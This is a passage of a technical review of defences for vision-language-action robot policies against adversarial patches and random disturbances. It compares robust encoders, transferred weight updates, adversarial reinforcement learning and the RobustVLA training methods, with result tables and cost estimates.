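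Malik and colleagues also adversarially trained the projector and language model with the encoder frozen. With the robust encoder, this raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. With the original CLIP, accuracy under attack stayed at zero and clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The rest of the model evidently could not make up for a fragile encoder, which is a good reason to harden the encoder first in a VLA too.

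### Why a robust CLIP encoder may not suit a robot

Nobody appears to have published a test of a robust CLIP encoder inside a VLA. The results from LLaVA suggest several difficulties.

VLAs often use other encoders. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) gives DINOv2 and SigLIP, the pair in OpenVLA, as typical examples. Hardening only one of them would probably achieve little. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA two encoders and measured its caption quality under attack. It scored 93.2 with a robust encoder alone, 12.4 with the original CLIP alone, and only 18.1 with both. With two robust encoders, it scored 94.4. A developer would therefore need robust versions of both DINOv2 and SigLIP. FARE could probably produce them, since its loss needs only an image encoder.

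Robot training can also change the encoder, as it did in OpenVLA. When Malik, Naseer and Khan let a robust encoder change during adversarial training, LLaVA's caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Ordinary robot training includes no attacks, so it might erode the robustness even more. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after a model has finished training. That would preserve the robustness, but every specialized policy would need its own FARE run.

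These encoders learned to resist small changes to every pixel, which doesn't guarantee that they can resist an adversarial patch. Some also cope badly with ordinary image problems. In the *Robust-LLaVA* tests, going from the mildest fog to the thickest lowered the caption score by 84% with FARE and by 14% with the original CLIP. For changes in contrast, the score fell by 94% with FARE and 31% with CLIP. An encoder with more extensive adversarial training lost 57% in fog and 96% with changed contrast. Encoders like these could do more harm than good in a robot that works under changing light.

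### Copying the change in the weights

Zhang and colleagues leave robot training as it is and transfer the result of hardening afterwards. Their method, the Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV), works as follows:

1. Harden the encoders of two source policies, here the ones for the Spatial and Object suites, with EDPA-AF.
2. Subtract each original encoder's weights from the hardened ones. The difference is that policy's update.
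3. Average the two updates, weight by weight.
4. Lengthen the average until it is as long as the source updates typically are.
5. Add the result to the encoder of a target policy, such as the one for Goal, and leave the rest of that policy alone.

If $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i^{\text{hard}}$ are the encoder's weights before and after hardening on source $i$, the calculation is

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{hard}}-\theta_i,\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2},\qquad \Delta_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\tfrac12\big(\|\Delta_1\|+\|\Delta_2\|\big)}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta$$

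where the length $\|\Delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared weight changes. The target policy plays no part in the calculation, and nobody has to generate patches for its tasks.

Step 4 is necessary because averaging shortens updates that point in different directions. The average of the arrows (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which is only 7.07 long. On OpenVLA-OFT, the cosine between the Spatial and Object updates was 0.094, so they were almost at right angles. For two updates of equal length $r$ with cosine $c$, the average has length

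$$r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}=10.600\times\sqrt{\frac{1.094}{2}}\approx 7.84$$

The source updates had an average length of 10.600, and the averaged update had a length of 7.841, almost exactly the length given by the formula. SN-TRV therefore multiplies the averaged update by 10.600/7.841 = 1.352, which adds about 68% of each source update to the target encoder instead of 50%.

A cosine of 0.094 is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because two unrelated random vectors with 600 million entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. The two hardening runs evidently made some of the same changes, although most of each update was specific to its run.

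### Success on suites left out of the hardening

The table extends the earlier comparison of undefended and directly hardened policies by adding policies with copied updates. All are tested under fixed EDPA patches, with both of OpenVLA-OFT's cameras attacked. Neither the Goal nor the Long suite was used to produce the updates.

| Policy | Suite | No hardening | Spatial update alone | SN-TRV | EDPA-AF on the target suite |
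|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 22.2% | 87.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 10.0% | 68.6% | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0% | 57.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0% | 12.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Goal | 49.6% | 85.6% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| π0 | Long | 32.8% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 72.6% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, a single update from Spatial provided most of the protection. SN-TRV came within one point of direct hardening on Goal, a gap that could be due to chance, and within six points on Long, a gap that probably isn't. As with EDPA-AF, new patches made against the modified policies did more harm, especially on Long.

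The protection may carry over so well because the suites are so similar. All four use the same arm, so if Xu and colleagues are right about overfitting to robot arms, an encoder that learned on Spatial not to mistake a patch for an arm would also resist patches better on Goal. Copying the update to a policy for a different arm would be a good test of this explanation.

The length of the update made a large difference. The plain average of the two OpenVLA-OFT updates reached only 76.6% on Goal and 62.0% on Long. Lengthening it raised success by 18.8 and 17.4 points without changing its direction. Zhang and colleagues also tried other multiples of the average:

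| Multiple of the average | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| 1.25 | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.352 (SN-TRV) | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.414 | 93.6% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 54.4% |

Multiplying the average of the two updates by SN-TRV's value worked best, but its lead over multiplying by √2 (about 1.414) is small enough to be due to chance. √2 is the value for two updates of equal length at right angles, so a developer with two nearly perpendicular updates could probably use it without measuring anything. Adding both updates in full, which is the same as doubling their average, made too large a change.

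These results also suggest that the protection comes partly from changes that the two updates don't share. Plain averaging weakens only the parts that differ, yet the plain average did worse than the Spatial update alone on both suites. In another test, Zhang and colleagues divided the encoder's weights into groups and kept only the half on which the two updates agreed most. With the same total length as SN-TRV, this version reached 89.4% on Goal and 70.6% on Long, so the groups with less agreement seem to help as well.

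On OpenVLA, SN-TRV nearly matched direct hardening. However, the team's EDPA-AF runs had protected OpenVLA far better than those of Xu and colleagues, and weaker source updates would presumably transfer less protection. Updates from SARF transferred about as well, giving 72.4% on Goal and 44.0% on Long, within about two points of SARF applied directly. In each case, the target policy resisted only the kinds of attack that the source training had covered.

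The π0 experiment was an easier test. One π0 policy handles all four suites, and the team hardened copies of it on Spatial and on Object, so adding the Spatial update to the original policy recreates the copy hardened on Spatial. The results show that hardening a policy on some of its tasks also protects it on the others. The OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT results, unlike the π0 results, show that an update can be transferred between separately trained policies. The π0 reference in the last column was also trained on all four suites, not only on the one tested.

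### Copied updates on a physical arm

Zhang and colleagues also tested copied updates in their π0 trials with printed EDPA patches. Each task received updates from two of the other tasks. The single-update column averages the results for each update used alone. Every figure comes from 100 trials, except those in the single-update column and the averages.

| Task | No patch, no hardening | No hardening | Single update | SN-TRV | EDPA-AF on the task |
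|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

SN-TRV recovered a little over half of the success lost to the patch. Its average was close to that of direct hardening, and 400 trials were too few to distinguish the two.

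In simulation, the Spatial update alone gave π0 at least 80% of the improvement that SN-TRV gave it, but on the physical arm, single updates gave only 28% of SN-TRV's improvement. The physical tasks may have less in common with one another than the LIBERO suites do, in which case the choice and number of source tasks would matter more on real robots. Zhang and colleagues did not test more than two sources at a time.

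### What each approach costs

SN-TRV needs no training for the target policy, and Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 50,000 steps it takes to harden that policy directly. But they leave out the 50,000 steps it took to harden each of the two sources.

If the source policies need protection anyway, SN-TRV saves 50,000 training steps with the first new policy. Hardening the policies for all four LIBERO suites would take 100,000 steps instead of 200,000. If a developer hardens the source policies only to obtain the updates, the method breaks even at two new policies and saves steps from the third onward. With ten new policies, it takes 100,000 steps instead of 500,000.

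To compare these costs with those of robust CLIP encoders, one can count image gradients, where one gradient means tracing the loss back through the encoder for a single image. EDPA-AF computes about three for each training image: one to adjust the patch, and two to update the encoder on the clean and patched versions. With 800,000 images, that makes 2.4 million. FARE goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs twice, with ten search steps and one update for each, for a total of about 28 million. (CLIP's original training covered 12.8 billion images, so this agrees with Schlarmann and colleagues' estimate that FARE costs about 0.2% as much.)

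| Method | One-time cost | Cost for each new policy |
|---|---|---|
| EDPA-AF | None | 2.4 million image gradients |
| SN-TRV, two sources | 4.8 million image gradients | None |
| FARE | 28 million image gradients | None, if robot training leaves the encoder frozen |
| AdPO | Similar to FARE, plus running a small language model | None, if robot training leaves the encoder frozen |

The counts are only a rough guide to compute, because CLIP's encoder is about half the size of OpenVLA's. Even so, one FARE run takes several times as much compute as hardening a single VLA encoder with EDPA-AF, and would save compute only if many policies could share the result.

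A developer whose policy handles many tasks at once may not need to transfer updates. The π0 reference, hardened once on all four suites, did about as well as SN-TRV, and that run presumably took half as many steps as hardening two sources. Copying updates makes more sense for a collection of specialized policies, or when new tasks keep arriving after hardening.

The policies in such a collection must also share an encoder architecture and starting weights. Networks trained from different starting weights can do the same job with differently arranged internal units, so adding one network's weight changes to another would alter the wrong connections. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues never transferred an update between OpenVLA and π0. The developer needs the source encoder's weights from before and after hardening and permission to modify the target's weights, which rules out policies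 available only through a company's servers.

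## Robust reinforcement learning against an adversary

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own attempts at a task. The policy acts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward actions more likely. Robust reinforcement learning turns this into a game by adding an adversary, a second agent that disturbs the policy within set limits and gains whatever reward the policy loses.

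The game between policy and adversary suits robots because its score covers a whole run, so the adversary searches for disturbances that do the most harm by the end of the run. EDPA-AF and SARF instead correct the vision encoder one image at a time.

The theory starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, the available actions, a reward $r$ at each step, and the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The robust Markov decision process dates from 2005. It replaces the single $p$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possibilities and asks for the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

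$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathcal{P}$ corresponds to the perturbation set, but it contains versions of the physics, such as a heavier bowl or a more slippery table, instead of altered images.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let the adversary apply forces to simulated robots, for example to both feet of a two-legged walker. The robot's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ both receive the true state:

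$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\mu(s_t),\quad f_t\sim\nu(s_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the force at step $t$. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion, so a policy that withstands pushes should also cope with a floor that has different friction.

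Training alternates between improving the robot for several rounds against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against the frozen robot. The adversary has to keep learning because the robot could overfit to a fixed one. When a cart was moving fast with a pole balanced on it, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, which forced the cart to go even faster. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

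With no adversary present, the best of 50 adversarially trained walker policies earned an average reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. Adversarial training did not improve this measure for three of the other four robots. Pinto and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack by training new adversaries against the finished policies, and the adversarially trained policies still did better than the ordinary ones.

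### An adversary that changes the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind SARF, studied an adversary that leaves the world alone and changes only what the policy receives. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with $\nu(s)$, chosen from a permitted set $B(s)$:

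$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t)$$

The next state still depends on the true current state. An adversarial patch is an attack in this game, with the added restriction that a printed pattern cannot change from frame to frame.

Observation attacks differ from changes in the physics because they can remove information. A robot pushed off course still receives its true position and can steer back, but a robot under an observation attack may correct an error that doesn't exist. Suppose a bowl is on the left or the right, reaching for the correct side gives a reward of 1, and the adversary can make each scene look like the other. A policy that reaches for wherever the bowl appears to be gets 0, while one that ignores the image and picks a side at random gets 0.5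 on average.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Zhang and colleagues prove that this may not hold when an adversary controls the observations, and that there may be no single policy that is best from every state. More training cannot solve that problem, so the perturbation set must leave the policy enough information to do the task.

They also prove a bound on the damage. The expected reward that the strongest adversary can remove is at most

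$$C\ \max_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any set of actions. The constant is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward for one step, while the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if an attack shifts the action probabilities by about one percentage point or less. Its practical value is that it suggests what to penalize.

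SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For each state the robot visits, SA-PPO looks for the permitted change to that state that most alters the robot's action, and the penalty trains the policy to reduce that alteration. The table gives average rewards for a simulated humanoid with 376 state values, each of which the adversary could change slightly.

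| Training | No attack | Random noise | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| PPO with attacks on half the training steps | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise did not harm the ordinary policy, but the strongest attack removed most of its reward. Attacking the policy during training, the obvious defence, made it perform very poorly even when it was not attacked afterwards, probably because a policy under attack has few successes to learn from. SA-PPO instead collects its experience without attacks and searches for them only to compute the penalty. It worked best on the humanoid. Under attack, a walker trained with SA-PPO kept only about half of its reward, and a hopper about 40%.

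A related penalty also worked on images. When the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, an ordinary network's score at the video game Pong fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A network trained with the penalty still scored 21. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), also trains the observation adversary by reinforcement learning, alternating between training it and training the agent.

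### An adversary that replaces the action

Tessler and colleagues, in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), let the adversary interfere between the policy's decision and the robot's movement. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim(1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)+\alpha\,\nu(\cdot|s_t)$$

At each step, the adversary chooses the action with probability $\alpha$. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) analyses the same setting. In a second version, the robot carries out a weighted average of its own action and the adversary's. In both versions, the designer chooses only $\alpha$ instead of listing possible disturbances. Tessler and colleagues found that this training improved performance even without disturbances, although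 their experiments occasionally contradicted their theory.

A suitable $\alpha$ for a robot arm may be very small. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the adversary would choose at least one action in 87% of 200-step runs. A walking robot can usually recover from one bad action, but an arm that opens its gripper at the wrong moment can drop an object out of reach.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

These experiments used small networks, most of which received joint angles and velocities directly. The lesson that carries over best to VLAs is that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to recover from its mistakes. Demonstrations usually show how to do a task when everything goes well. During reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own mistakes, and any action that rescues a run earns a reward and becomes more probable. Guo and colleagues note that this avoids the quadratic growth in errors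 that copying demonstrations can cause. The method of Ross and colleagues also avoids this growth, but it needs an expert.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* measured the effect of reinforcement learning on OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to put one of 16 objects on a plate, with 16 table surfaces and random starting positions. One copy of the model learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion planner, and adding more hardly helped. The other copy learned from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, receiving a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate.

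PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one. If $w$ is their ratio and $\hat A$ the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after the action than expected, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w\hat A,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. This prevents a few lucky runs from changing the policy too much.

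| Test | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Object moved during the run | 28.6% | 74.5% |
| Unfamiliar starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Unfamiliar table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |

When the simulator moved the object during a run, the policy trained with reinforcement learning kept 79% of the success rate it had under training conditions, while the policy trained on demonstrations kept 37%. The first policy also learned to retry failed grasps, whereas the second continued as if it were holding the object. With an unfamiliar table, however, both kept about 90%. Reinforcement learning made the policy much better at recovering from errors, but it did little to help with visual changes beyond raising the success rate under training conditions.

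The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the motion planner's demonstrations contained no recoveries to copy. It also covers only one kind of task, in simulation, with only random shifts and no adversary in training or testing.

Recovery matters for defending against patches because Wu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT often failed even after they removed the patch. They trained a new policy to copy the original policy's actions, so they could use only states from which the original would succeed without the patch. Reinforcement learning does not have this restriction and could in principle teach the policy to recover from the other states. But while a patch stays in view, the policy still relies on corrupted features when it tries to recover, so better recovery cannot replace a more robust encoder.

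### Post-training under random disturbances

Post-training here means further training of a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, post-train a VLA with PPO while adding random noise to its images and actions. (Guo and colleagues gave the same name to a method that trains on recorded demonstrations.) Two penalties join the PPO loss. One limits how far the average action moves between updates. The other limits how sharply the probability of the chosen action $a$ depends on the observation $s$:

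$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\|\nabla_s \log\pi_\theta(a|s)\|^2,\ G_{\max}\big)\big]$$

where $G_{\max}$ caps the penalty. For a very small change of length $\epsilon$, the most that the log-probability can shift is about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\|$. The penalty therefore guards against the worst tiny change without a search. A patch makes large changes to a few pixels, where this approximation need not hold.

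A second version adds a curriculum, which raises the noise when the policy succeeds often and lowers it when success drops. The table gives success rates on LIBERO with rotated images and random action errors. RIPT-VLA is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only success.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, demonstrations only | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
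| Spatial | 84.2% | 86.0% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Object | 71.2% | 72.2% | 68.2% | 82.0% |
| Goal | 81.6% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Long | 40.8% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Average | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

Nearly all the benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning came from the Long suite, where success rose by 31 points, compared with one or two on the others. This fits the OpenVLA results, since long tasks give a robot the most chances to go wrong and recover. The two penalties added only half a point to the average, which could easily be chance. The curriculum added 3.4 points, mostly on Object, but success on Goal fell.

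The policies' success rates differed little when only the images were altered. The average success rate across shifted, rotated, recoloured and partly hidden images was 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, 80.8% for RIPT-VLA and 82.5% for RobustVLA. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the policies against optimized disturbances.

In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a method called PAIR-VLA to teach the policy more directly which changes matter. During PPO training, PAIR-VLA makes two altered copies of each image. In the first, it removes irrelevant objects and changes the background, then penalises the policy if its action distribution differs from that for the original image. In the second, it moves or turns the target object and rewards the policy for responding differently. Random colour augmentation had taught SmolVLA to ignore colour even when the task depended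 on it. A reward like the second could discourage that, but Peng and colleagues applied it only to the object's position and orientation.

The task was again to put an object on a plate, with other objects in the way. Across four kinds of unfamiliar scene, the method raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 77.9% with ordinary PPO to 87.0%, and π0.5's from 46.3% to 62.9%. Under unfamiliar lighting, π0.5 improved from 28.5% to 51.7%, although neither altered copy had changed the lighting. Most of π0.5's average gain came from the first penalty, which alone raised its success rate to 58.9%, while the second term alone raised it to only 48.0%. Both the altered copies and the test scenes were drawn at random, so these figures do not measure robustness to an attacker. All the tests were in simulation, and the method used the simulator's exact object outlines to make the copies.

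### Why the adversary is missing

No published study appears to use reinforcement learning to post-train a VLA against an adversary that controls the image, the forces or the actions, though some work applies adversarial reinforcement learning to the embedding of the written instruction. The nearest experiment on LIBERO is in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), where one language-model agent builds the robot's policy, apparently as program code, and a second acts as its opponent. With GPT-6.1 Sol in both roles, average success on 29 tasks rose from 66.0% to 87.0%. Revising a program takes far less practice than retraining a network with billions of weights.

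Reinforcement learning for a VLA takes a lot of computing time and many robot actions. The OpenVLA experiment took about 42 hours on one data-centre graphics card for a single kind of task, even though it trained only a small set of added weights and one output layer. It needed about 400,000 steps to start outperforming the demonstration-trained policy in unfamiliar scenes. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, a physical arm would need more than 18 hours of continuous movement to take that many steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) therefore uses simulation for reinforcement learning and real demonstrations to keep the policy suited to a physical robot.

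An adversary adds computation because it must be trained too. This was manageable for Pinto and colleagues, whose networks had only about 5,700 weights. A second network as large as OpenVLA would also need a lot of memory. In experiments with OpenVLA, giving the part that estimates future rewards its own backbone raised memory use from 44.4 to 81.3 gigabytes.

Sparse rewards make a strong adversary especially troublesome. RIPT-VLA and RobustVLA run the policy several times from the same start and compare each reward $r_k$ with the average of the others:

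$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r_j$$

If one of eight runs succeeds, its actions get an advantage of +1 and those of each failed run get −1/7. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight runs. OpenVLA completed no LIBERO runs under EDPA, so training against full-strength patches would give it nothing to learn from. OpenVLA-OFT completed 13.6% of its runs on LIBERO-Long, so about 69% of its groups of eight would include at least one success.

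Rewards for partial progress would help, but someone has to define them. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difficulty and suggests getting rewards from learned world models.

Pinto and colleagues had already warned that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an adversary rewarded only for harm will almost always choose the largest disturbance. It gives the adversary some reward for weak disturbances, so that the disturbances grow as the driver improves. A defender could similarly start with small patches and enlarge them as the policy's success rate rises.

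An adversary can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, argues that an attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, which lets the robot overfit to it. The paper therefore gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures.

Even a well-matched robot and adversary may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the robot picks a number $x$ to raise the reward $xy$, and the adversary picks $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a round, or about 145-fold over 1,000 rounds. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Large networks make the problem harder, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the equilibrium as typically difficult to find.

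A defender could avoid several of these problems by combining SA-PPO with PAIR-VLA. Both penalize the policy for acting differently when an observation is altered, but SA-PPO searches for the worst alteration and PAIR-VLA draws one at random. Replacing PAIR-VLA's random background with an optimized patch would add worst-case search without a second large network. The policy would still practise on clean images, so it would keep earning rewards even if practising on patched images would make every run fail.

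## Training the whole policy from demonstrations with chosen disturbances

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator or a physical robot for practice, but most VLAs learn only from recorded demonstrations, which contain no images of what would have happened after a disturbed action. These missing images matter most in long tasks, where early errors accumulate, as *STRONG-VLA* (2026) notes.

RobustVLA, the training method of Guo and colleagues, works around the missing images by disturbing the recorded examples themselves. It retrains the whole policy instead of only the vision encoder. On π0, it updates every weight in the action expert and a small set of added weights in the vision-language model. (The method of the same name by Zhang and colleagues uses reinforcement learning.)

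### Errors in the demonstrated action

In ordinary training, π0 receives a mixture of noise $\epsilon$ and the demonstrated actions $A$, and learns to output the direction $A-\epsilon$. RobustVLA adds an error $\delta$ to the demonstrated actions and searches for the error that most increases the flow-matching loss:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le 0.03}\ \big\|v_\theta(A^{\tau}+\tau\delta,\ o)-(A+\delta-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

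Each number in an action runs from −1 to 1, so the limit of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range. The search takes three projected gradient steps of 0.01. The error appears twice because it changes both the mixture the network receives and the direction it should output.

Take a single number with a demonstrated value of 0.50 and noise of 0.10, so that the correct direction is 0.40. If the network outputs 0.42, it is off by 0.02. The most harmful error is then about −0.03, which lowers the target to 0.37 and raises the squared loss from 0.0004 to 0.0025. (This ignores the slight change in the network's own output.)

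In general, if the network is off by $e$, the worst error raises the loss to

$$(|e|+0.03)^2=e^2+0.06\,|e|+0.0009$$

The last term is constant, so the search in effect adds a penalty on the absolute size of the mistake, much like the loss OpenVLA-OFT uses. This penalty is three times the ordinary loss for a mistake of 0.02, but only 12% of it for a mistake of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the method penalizes outliers, meaning actions the policy fits badly, but the penalty adds proportionally less to the loss for those actions. They also compare the method to label smoothing, in which slightly altered answers keep a network from becoming overconfident, and this comparison seems to fit the formula better.

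Under either explanation, the policy does not learn where a disturbed action leads, because the observation $o$ is still the recorded one, taken with the arm on its normal path. The training may make the policy's output steadier, but it cannot teach the policy to bring the arm back after a push.

The method also assumes that a lower flow-matching loss means more completed tasks. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the worst-case loss and success under action noise. This correlation was probably calculated from only four policies (the original π0 and three versions trained with different limits on the error), because the success rates it covers span the same range as theirs.

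For OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, RobustVLA alters each action before converting it to a token. It keeps the altered action within the original bin or a neighbouring one.

### The same action for a disturbed input

When the camera image or the instruction changes but the task does not, RobustVLA keeps the demonstrated action as the right answer. Dust on the lens does not move the bowl. With $\omega(o)$ for the disturbed observation, the objective is

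$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \big\|v_\theta(A^{\tau},\ \omega(o))-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies a similar idea to camera positions by training flow-based policies to respond alike to different views of the same scene.

RobustVLA has many kinds of disturbance to choose from, and some stop being harmful sooner than others. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. At training step $n$, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

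$$r(\omega)+\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N(\omega)}}$$

Here $r(\omega)$ is the disturbance's harm, measured as the rescaled increase it causes in the flow-matching loss, and $N(\omega)$ is the number of times training has used that disturbance. The square-root term favours rarely used disturbances, since their estimated harm may be wrong or out of date.

Suppose that in 100 steps training has used dead pixels 60 times, colour changes 30 times and blur 10 times, and that their harm is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.8 + 0.28 = 1.08, 0.7 + 0.39 = 1.09 and 0.2 + 0.68 = 0.88. The rule picks colour changes, although dead pixels do more harm. If the harm stayed the same, it would pick colour changes for three steps and then return to dead pixels. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign that would favour the mildest disturbance, presumably by mistake.)

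After picking a disturbance, RobustVLA searches, again in three steps, for the most harmful further change of up to 8/255 per pixel. The final loss adds the ordinary loss, the action-error loss and the input loss with equal weight. The searches slow training, but the finished policy runs as fast as π0.

### Large gains for image noise, small ones for action noise

Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on LIBERO under 17 disturbances: five to the actions, six to the image, three to the environment and three to the instruction. Average success rose from 62.6% to 76.6% on π0 and from 34.4% to 47.6% on OpenVLA. With no disturbance, π0's success rate dropped only from 96.0% to 95.5%. The table shows ten of the 17 disturbances.

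| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels (10% of the image) | 20.8% | 93.8% | 21.6% | 68.9% |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 60.9% |
| Image rotated by up to 20° | 73.3% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.6% |
| Image shifted by up to 15% | 74.6% | 92.7% | 42.9% | 47.3% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 69.5% | 31.0% | 38.1% |
| Changing light | 94.3% | 95.6% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
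| Constant action error | 23.0% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 24.9% |
| Uniform action noise | 63.5% | 69.8% | 25.4% | 37.6% |
| Gaussian action noise | 31.4% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 10.1% |
| Pushes on the arm | 37.1% | 40.8% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

Dead pixels and Gaussian image noise account for nearly half of the total gain for both policies. Over the other 15 disturbances, π0's average rose by 8 points, compared with 14 over all 17. Training also seems to have included most of the image disturbances in the test, so the large gains show that the policy can learn to tolerate particular faults but are weaker evidence that it can tolerate unfamiliar ones. π0 gained less than four points on pushes to the arm, which were not part of training.

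Action noise hurt the original π0 most. Its success rate averaged 44.5% under the five kinds of action noise and 62.6% under the six image disturbances. Noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of the range, cut its success to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. RobustVLA raised success by only 8.7 points at 0.1. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA. That holds for random disturbances of equal relative size, but an optimized patch can make OpenVLA fail every task with no disturbance added to its actions.

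A constant error is especially harmful because it adds up. Over 100 steps, an uncorrected error of 0.03 grows to 3.0, while uniform noise of up to 0.04 in either direction mostly cancels and typically adds up to about 0.23. The constant error is also the only one of the five that stays within the 0.03 limit used in training, which may be why RobustVLA helped most there. The other action disturbances exceed the limit, some of them greatly. Sudden spikes, for example, have a size of 1. (Guo and colleagues give the Gaussian action noise a standard deviation of 0.3. This is probably a misprint, since π0 completed 31.4% of runs under it but none under noise of 0.1.)

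Raising the training limit from 0.03 to 0.06 left average success under action noise almost unchanged (53.3% to 53.2%) and lowered clean success to 93.9%. Larger errors in the recorded actions evidently cannot replace images of what happens after an error.

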